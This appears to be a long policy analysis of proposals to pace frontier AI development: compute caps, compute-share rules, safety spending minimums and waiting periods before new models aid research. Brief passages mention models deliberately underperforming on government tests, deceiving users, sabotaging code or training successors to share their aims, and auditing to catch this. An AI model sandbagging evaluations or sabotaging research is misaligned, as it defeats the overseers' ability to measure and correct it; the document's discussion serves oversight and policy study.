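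The draft treaty contains no schedule for raising its ceiling and no market in compute permits. Such a market would presumably resemble emissions trading. A regulator would issue permits for a fixed number of operations each year, and developers who needed more could buy them from others. If the regulator doubled the number of permits every year, for example, it would cap the growth rate of the whole industry. Trading would direct compute to whoever valued it most, and the permit price would show how much the limit was costing.

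But the analogy with emissions is imperfect, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the danger from AI depends heavily on how much compute goes into a single model. A rich developer could buy enough permits for one enormous run while total compute stayed within the limit. A permit market would therefore also need a ceiling on individual runs, and it would need much the same monitoring of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement without trading, in which each developer or researcher gets a fixed budget, such as $10^{21}$ FLOP a month.

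### Whether caps slow the search for better methods

All these ceilings would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding better methods. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, examined how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had published details of their training. For each technique, he used the original paper to estimate, where he could, the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

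Many of the 36 techniques needed very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on a machine with eight chips. Nine techniques used a negligible number of operations, because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently and so can be tested without a long training run. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

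Barnett then imagined caps at different levels and counted the techniques whose experiments would have fitted under them. A cap on operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, as would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. The treaty's limits are looser. Its ceiling on training runs is far above GPT-2's compute, and anyone could keep 16 H100s without declaring them.

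The count is rough, with errors in both directions. Researchers working under a cap would use their compute more carefully, so more techniques might have survived than he found. But published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the larger tests that show whether an idea works at scale. The count also leaves out closed models and techniques for later stages of training.

A larger problem is that half of the techniques may not account for half of the progress. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the gain may appear only in large training runs.

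Caps may also have more effect in the future. Excluding techniques that used very little compute, the compute used to develop new techniques has grown about 2.5x a year. If that continued, the median technique in 2028 would take $10^{24}$ FLOP of experiments, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. His study is fairly good evidence that a small research group can find useful methods, but it does not show how quickly a capped industry would advance.

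The treaty deals with this problem by restricting the research too, for which Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Second, some discoveries bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

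The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Some of this research could continue under monitoring. The rest would be illegal to conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

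To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The nearest precedent is American nuclear secrecy law, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

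Research bans are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A better way of training a medical model may also improve a general one, so officials would constantly have to decide which research the ban covers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

Automated research makes this harder still, because interviewing scientists is of little use if AI systems do the work. The draft treaty does not restrict inference, on the assumption that existing models cannot do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable in August 2025, but developers have since used models for more of their research. A treaty signed today would probably have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to verify than training.

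### Whether the chance to impose a ceiling is passing

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments are losing the ability to impose a regime like this. He lists 15 developments that would weaken it and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. These five include continued progress in methods and the creation of a model that is catastrophically dangerous or could help build one that is.

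His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no developer can prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres.

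Barnett's evidence that the opportunity for control is disappearing is the spread of chips through smuggling and legal sales, published methods for training across distant sites, and the race to automate AI research. These trends are real, but he does not measure how quickly they are removing the option. He accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early, but the same reasoning would have supported acting in any earlier year. He also notes that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and that chip production remains concentrated, both of which still favour control.

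Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. If methods improved 3x a year, an undeclared cluster of that size could match Grok 4 with a year-long run after a little over six years. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, it could do so after three years. These rough estimates assume that small runs benefit fully from better methods, which may well be false. But if the research ban failed, the treaty's ceiling might protect the world for years rather than the decades its drafters want.

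For now, Barnett recommends much milder policies than the treaty, including tracking chips, developing ways to monitor their use, and requiring companies to tell governments about their models' abilities. These policies would also help to enforce weaker limits and are worth considering even if the opportunity to act is disappearing slowly. An immediate ban on large training runs needs stronger evidence.

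Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, doubt for a different reason that limits on compute can keep advanced AI in a few hands. They compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6x a year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. The measure is loss, a model's error in predicting text, which falls more and more slowly as compute rises. The gap between the two developers after $t$ years is

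$$\Delta L(t) = A\left[(g_h g_a)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C_0$ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, and $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how loss falls with compute. The yearly growth factors are $g_h = 1.4$ for hardware, $g_a = 2.8$ for methods and $g_i = 3.6$ for spending. The rich developer pulls ahead at first, but later both terms approach zero and the gap closes, however fast spending grows. The gap peaks after a little more than three years with $\alpha = 0.155$, and after about ten years with an older estimate of 0.057.

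The evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) to run had moved much closer to the best models on a standard test. But that finding is about the cost of running models, while the treaty limits the compute used to train them. For training, the researchers had to use model size as a stand-in for compute, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They also warn that a small difference in loss (prediction error) can hide a large difference in ability, especially in competition, and that newer training methods teach models more than how to predict human text.

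For a treaty, what a developer can achieve on a small budget matters more than how far it lags behind the frontier. In the model by Gundlach and colleagues, a fixed budget buys 3.9x more effective compute each year because hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. The treaty restricts research into both. If those restrictions worked, small developers' capabilities would largely stop growing. Otherwise, capability would spread to developers too small for inspectors to find, even if every large data centre obeyed the ceiling.

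## Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research

A single government could impose a compute share rule on the companies in its territory without waiting for a treaty. The companies could still buy as many chips as they liked.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposed specific minimums in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. Each American frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, the experiments, data generation and training that make models stronger. The group worked on its ideas for about a week and calls them tentative.

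Either minimum could on its own slow development if it were high enough. Together, they let companies keep earning money while safety research gets far more compute than it has now. A customer share of 100% would amount to a pause in training, since a company would have to leave idle any chips its customers did not need. The group sees this as a stopgap that the government could order at short notice, until it has rules for resuming training.

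The group is confident that it would be right to slow AI aggressively from about the stage it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that stage range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to do so before then, but all favour starting a moderate trial now. Their first choice is a minimum share of 5% to 20% of compute for safety research.

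### How auditors would check the shares

Auditors from the government or an independent organisation would work inside each company, with the access of a trusted employee, and check that the chips it counts as serving customers actually do. A company could try to get around the rule by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buying that data, or by training on records of customers' use. The rule would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if penalties were harsh enough, but it would still prefer auditors.

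The safety share is harder to check because much research advances both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with this compute. A company that used the compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

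Complete openness might make safety research less relevant to the models people use, because researchers would avoid testing their methods on the company's production code to keep its secrets from being published. The group would allow some exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for more, but the auditors would make sure that any capability advance was published. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research. Once the publication rules seemed to work, the government could raise it to 25%.

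The government would also test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and change the shares if capability rose too fast. A company might make its models underperform on the tests on purpose, but the group expects auditors to catch this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks and checking whether its score jumps.

In November two members of the group, Dean and Larsen (2026), proposed a more direct rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which would cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. The company would log every job on its chips, and AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs. Any job that advances capability would count towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. The company would publish the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work. An outside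 auditor would verify all of this.

This brings back the disputed line between safety and capability research, which the August proposal tried to avoid. Dean and Larsen admit that the line is hard to define and that a company could misclassify work without intending to deceive anyone. They say that a company with a strong motive to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a 15% cap could in practice allow 21%, and the error would exceed the 5% that the August proposal leaves for capability research.

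### Why a share delays growth without bounding it

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research. A 5% limit cuts this to 5 units, a tenfold reduction. If the company's total compute grows 2.5x a year, the same 5% is worth 12.5 units after one year and 31 after two. After about two and a half years it is worth 50 units again. In general, if a rule cuts the research share from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and total compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, research compute regains its old level after

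$$t = \frac{\ln(s_0/s_1)}{\ln g}$$

years.

The share of compute spending that goes to research and development differs between companies and changes quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that it was about three quarters at OpenAI in 2024 and about half in 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, analyses the accounts that Anthropic filed before its planned stock market listing. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers, an estimated 66% or more went to training, research and internal use, and the rest went to serving free users. A 5% limit would require Anthropic to cut the share for training, research and internal use roughly 13-fold.

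| Yearly growth in total compute | From 50% to 5% | From 66% to 5% | From 66% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.7 years | 6.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 2.5x | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 3.8x | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

The columns show how long research compute takes to return to its starting level. The last row uses the growth rate of Anthropic's compute bill, which rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. That pace probably can't last. Anthropic's total compute bill would have to exceed $230 billion a year for a 5% share to pay for as much research as the company did in early 2026.

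After the initial cut, research compute grows as fast as before. The company has a tenth of the research compute it would otherwise have had, but it can still eventually reach any level. To hold research compute constant while total compute grew 2.5x a year, the regulator would have to cut the permitted share by 60% every year, from 5% to 2% and then to 0.8%.

The rule makes capability research expensive to expand, because under the 70/25/5 split each additional chip for it requires 20 additional chips in total, 14 of which must serve outside customers. A shortage of customers could therefore limit growth more than one would expect from the percentages. Anthropic has little reason to worry about that yet, since customer demand exceeds its available compute, according to its filing.

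### How much time a share rule would buy

To model its proposal, the AI Futures Project assumed that the shares take effect at the Automated Coder milestone and that 5% of compute goes to capability research from then on. It also assumed that safety research advances capability as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research would. The effective share for capability research is then 10%, the same as under a 90% customer minimum with no safety requirement. For everything else, it used the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. The group reports that the rule lengthens the period of automated research, but that most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability.

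In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that, for the November version, a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress driven by automated research) by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

Gan's model makes it easier to see where such numbers come from. The speed of research depends on $(xK)^{\varepsilon}$, where $x$ is the research share and $K$ is the company's total compute. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, a cut in the share to a quarter halves the speed. Total compute doubles every six months, and stronger models also speed up research. At full speed, with half of all compute in research, a developer takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the best human experts. With a constant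 share $x$, it takes

$$T = 12 \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{\sqrt{x/0.5}}\right)$$

months. Halving the research share delays the end by only 4.1 months. Without growth in compute the delay would be 7.5 months.

Gan does not work out the 70/25/5 split, but putting $x = 0.05$ into the formula gives 33 months instead of 18, a delay of about 15 months. Varying $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 1 gives delays of roughly 11 to 19 months. If safety work leaks as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, $x$ is effectively 0.10 and the 15-month delay falls to about 10 months. A delay of around a year therefore seems plausible on these assumptions. This is not independent confirmation, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

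The formula also shows why the extra time comes early. With a 5% share, progress at the start runs at 32% of its speed without the rule. By the time the company reaches the highest capabilities, its total compute has grown so much that progress there runs at 76% of its speed without the rule.

Capability also responds weakly to compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. The rule therefore does less damage to a company's lead, but it also gains less time than a tenfold cut would suggest.

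### Stockpiles and other weaknesses

A company that knows a limit is coming could generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it when training resumes. Its engineers could also keep making existing models more efficient to run, even if all its compute had to serve customers. The AI Futures Project calls these the biggest pitfalls of pausing this way, but replies that the company would still have no compute to train a frontier model. That holds for a full pause but is weaker for the 70/25/5 split, because the company could use the remaining 5% for training, and a stockpile of good data would make that 5% more productive.

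The rule also creates a compute overhang, since a developer that uses 5% of its compute for capability research could use 20 times as much as soon as the rule ended, by turning customers away. Under the AI Futures Project's separate plan for an international agreement, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would forbid the dangerous ones. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a defector could similarly start using all the forbidden algorithms almost at once. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute is a serious problem for a long international agreement. It worries less about a rule in the United States alone, which it expects to last at most a year or so because of competition from China.

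The objection that the group takes most seriously concerns the timing of the delay. It would much rather slow AI down late than early, because later mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. That is one reason it would eventually prefer to cap the risk each company may run. Barring companies from doing AI research with any model less than nine months old would also shift more of the delay to when models are more capable. In favour of minimum shares, the group argues that they apply equally to every company and leave officials little room to punish one they dislike. A company could still bribe an inspector, but misused compute is easier to prove than a biased judgement about risk. An early delay also has some value while security is poor, because spies have less to steal.

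### Mandatory spending on safety

Proposals to reserve a fixed share of resources for safety are older than the idea of pacing, and Gan mentions two. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

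OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its pledge in May 2024, less than a year after announcing the pledge. The pledge would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's compute anyway, because it covered a fixed amount. If a company's compute grows 2.5x a year, 20% of today's total is 1.3% of the total three years later. A percentage of current compute, as in the 2026 proposals, would grow with the total.

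In practice, safety research still gets far less than a third of compute. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic calls these numbers conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If research takes about 66% of the company's compute, safety gets around 4% of the total. A 5% minimum would therefore change little at Anthropic, whereas a 25% minimum would require about six times as much compute for safety as it uses now.

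Anthropic released the figure voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. In it, Anthropic promises that the outside evaluators it plans to bring in will monitor such numbers. The paper does not commit Anthropic to a minimum share, though the company expects its allocation to shift if developers coordinate on pacing.

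Estimates of how much a larger share would improve safety are mostly guesswork. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like watching models in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. On those assumptions, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning about safety by only 62%.

Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety research. Taking it from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays new capabilities. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that would be freed once the research was finished. In the baseline model, taking compute from capability research loses less value whenever that research uses more than about 64% of compute, even if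 customers could use every chip it later frees. Anthropic may be above that threshold, since at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower. The result also depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra service to customers falls, a rate Gan chose rather than estimated.

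In the model, if the compute for extra safety research comes out of customers' share, the best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and reduces that share later. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A constant safety share lowers this to 58%, and the best schedule lowers it to 51% for the same loss to customers. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against everything that follows and because early compute is worth less to customers. The AI Futures Project would instead start at 5% and raise the share later, because regulators need to learn how to run the scheme.

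ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, would also wait. Companies would commit to a 25% safety share by the time the Epoch Capabilities Index reaches 205, and to more after that. This is a growth-indexed obligation, with a percentage borrowed from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the trigger is about two and a half years away. The post concedes that 25% would be far too little by then, and defends it as something companies might actually accept.

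Gan's schedule assumes that what researchers learn from weak models stays just as useful for strong ones. If researchers learn much more from current models than they did from earlier ones, as Amodei believes, some of the effort should come later. That would justify spreading safety spending out, but hardly waiting until AI is close to outperforming the best human experts.

### Thresholds before shares

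IFP's version of pacing would move compute to much the same uses, but only past a risk threshold and by incentives instead of fixed percentages. It suggests five criteria for any policy adopted in the meantime. The policy should:

- target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
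- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The 70/25/5 split does badly on the first criterion because it would cut harmless capability research as deeply as dangerous research. It does well on the second because customers would get much more compute. A trial at 5% would easily pass on cost, but the full split would be very expensive if the feared acceleration never came. The split treats cautious and careless American companies alike but does not bind their foreign rivals. Fixed percentages are harder to misuse than judgements about risk, though auditors inside every company would still have considerable power.

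IFP's alternative is more precisely targeted but much less developed. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for AI expertise, to draft guidelines with the companies. These would set the risk thresholds, suggest how to divide resources between capability and safety, and explain how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies commercially. One incentive IFP mentions is government contracts that subsidise compute for alignment teams. IFP does not think the automation seen so far justifies carrying out such a plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

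Waiting for a threshold avoids years of needless restriction if AI research never accelerates much, but it requires officials to recognise the threshold in time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached Automated Coder, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Regular compute disclosures and a small minimum share for safety research would reduce that risk with little burden on developers, because auditors would already be in place when the government had to decide whether to raise the shares.

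## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period restricts what a company may do with its newest model, but not how many chips it buys or how it divides them up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) made such a "speed limit" one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait.

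### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

Under Amodei's rule, a developer that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities than its earlier ones could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The law would cover only frontier developers and exempt safety work, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site.

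*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning at length. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a broad spectrum. At one end, developers have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks may soon be possible and says no company should attempt. He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between the two. Companies could go on automating research, but no model could start on its successor straight away. He compares the wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

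Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it immediately for safety and alignment research. Diario TI describes the company's voluntary measures, which include a six-week delay in training its next model, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei admits that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

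### How much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research

A waiting period can slow research only as much as new models speed it up. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October. The team examined test scores of released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

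METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The scores are on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

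People still run the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. Employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's overall progress has only about doubled, so either employees overestimate the help or most of it doesn't turn into better models. METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

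The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

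Unreleased models also explain why Epoch AI's public index shows no recent speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump, but he thinks that argument is untenable once internal models are included. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

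Despite the acceleration, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

### How much delay a wait produces

Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to develop. If all research stopped during a 60-day wait, the cycle would lengthen by half, to 180 days. In practice researchers would carry on with the previous model, so they would lose only the extra speed that the new one offers. If research goes $r$ times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of $w$ days adds

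$$d = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

days to the cycle, because $w$ days of work with the old model achieve as much as $w/r$ days with the new one.

| Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old one ($r$) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5x | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2x | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
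| 3x | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

At Anthropic, a single generation probably belongs near the top of the table for now, since a full year of new models raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.7. A 60-day wait would then delay each generation by about a week. The delay would grow as models took over more of the research, and would approach the full 60 days if a new model ever did nearly all of it.

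The formula assumes that each wait ends before the next model is ready, which may already be false. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If a new model is finished every five or six weeks, one or two newer models would usually be finished and waiting by the end of a 60-day wait. Calculating the total effect requires a simulation in which slower research at each step also delays every later step.

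*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a simulation based on the AI Futures Project's latest model of how automated research would accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, so the total delay was between two and three times the length of the wait. The reason they give is the same as in the formula, that research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had hoped for in September.

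Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar results from his group's own modelling:

| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The real delay would probably be smaller, because Amodei's version of the rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and a company could immediately use any new model that fell just short of that.

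The two analyses agree partly because they rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, and changing one of its assumptions can matter more than the wait itself. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant that separates two kinds of research judgement: knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, and knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model. The second is harder to practise because it takes real-world experience. If AI improves at both equally fast, it outperforms top human experts at almost everything by June 2027 in this variant, with no waiting period. If it improves only a sixth as fast at the second, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month delay is about five times the one Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait.

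The estimate of 126 days is therefore much too precise. A delay of some months still seems about right for a fast takeoff (a rapid climb from automated research to superintelligence). In a slower takeoff, each model would speed up research less, so the wait would matter less. A few months would be a large change if the faster forecasts are right. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027, according to ronbodkin. If a rule began in January 2027, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lengthen the six months left until that date by more than half.

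### Whether a short wait is worth having

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from an AI it can no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the company would gain $6 \times 14 = 84$ days. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic. If research instead continued during each wait at two thirds of its new speed ($r = 1.5$), the formula gives 28 days for the same six generations, or 120 days if each wait lasted 60 days. Both figures are close to what Gould and Bostock found.

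Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do, and he wants Anthropic to stop altogether. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how dangerous Anthropic's work is and what would happen if the company stopped. Someone who shares Häggström's view of the danger would find 90 days inadequate too.

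Amodei argues that even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, The Straits Times reports. This defence of the trial doesn't depend on the number of days gained. The delay would prevent the shortest version of the loop, in which a model begins changing its successor's training before anyone has examined it. Because safety work is exempt, staff could spend the two weeks checking whether the model deceives its users or sabotages code.

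Two weeks may be too short for that. annawang (2026) points out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that some problems take longer to surface, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model has a memory. Longer waits would allow more time to test for these problems. Lifland still values the trial as practice, and calls its effect "non-negligible" if Anthropic keeps it up while AI research becomes automated. The trial does little to slow development, but it could show whether a company can keep its engineers from using a better tool for two weeks.

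### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project's version would allow companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. These older models could not catch up with newer ones during the wait, so a company's research tools would always be well behind its best model.

How far a waiting period holds back research tools depends on the speed of AI progress. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 14-day wait holds them back by half a point, a 60-day wait by about two points and a nine-month wait by about ten. If the pace doubled, the nine-month gap would grow to 21 points, slightly more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rule therefore becomes stricter when progress speeds up, even if no regulator notices the change.

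The group's modelling supports this. Compared with minimum shares of compute, the nine-month rule allows faster progress while models are weak and slows it more once they are strong. It also has the largest effect in the scenarios where AI research would otherwise accelerate fastest. The group hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly, since they would expect it to impose little burden.

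The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the usual order. Society would then have time to respond to a model's abilities before they were used to build a stronger one.

But if the rule bound only American companies, early public release would let a foreign developer sign up as a customer and use the new model for its own AI research months before the company that made it could. When a nine-month rule ended, the company's researchers would also gain nine months' worth of better tools at once. This jump would be much smaller with a 60-day rule. A waiting period creates no compute overhang, however, because unlike a limit on compute for research, it doesn't leave chips idle or divert them to customers.

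Lifland welcomes Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days as a first step and recommends a longer one. He doesn't think a waiting period of any length would be enough, because he expects that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

### Deciding what counts as AI research

Someone has to decide which uses of a model the rule forbids. An engineer who asks a new model to speed up a data-processing program may be doing routine maintenance or shortening the next training run. The AI Futures Project would have auditors judge whether each model is conducting or assisting AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error but has not tested it.

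Exemptions make the judgement harder. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give up the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests allowing safety research only on the minimum share of compute whose results companies would have to publish.

As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, nobody outside Anthropic can currently check the 14-day trial. The company also decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September, and they could in principle examine the records of what a new model did in its first two weeks. METR's experience suggests that such evaluators can state their conclusions freely while the company withholds much of the evidence. Such limited access would be tolerable for a voluntary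 trial, but a legal requirement would need a regulator with the right to see the records.

annawang's proposal, published on 11 November, mostly avoids the dispute by blocking nearly all internal use. A developer could use a new version of a model only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, the numbers that training produces. It would fix the date on which the wait began and stop the company from swapping in a different version later. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

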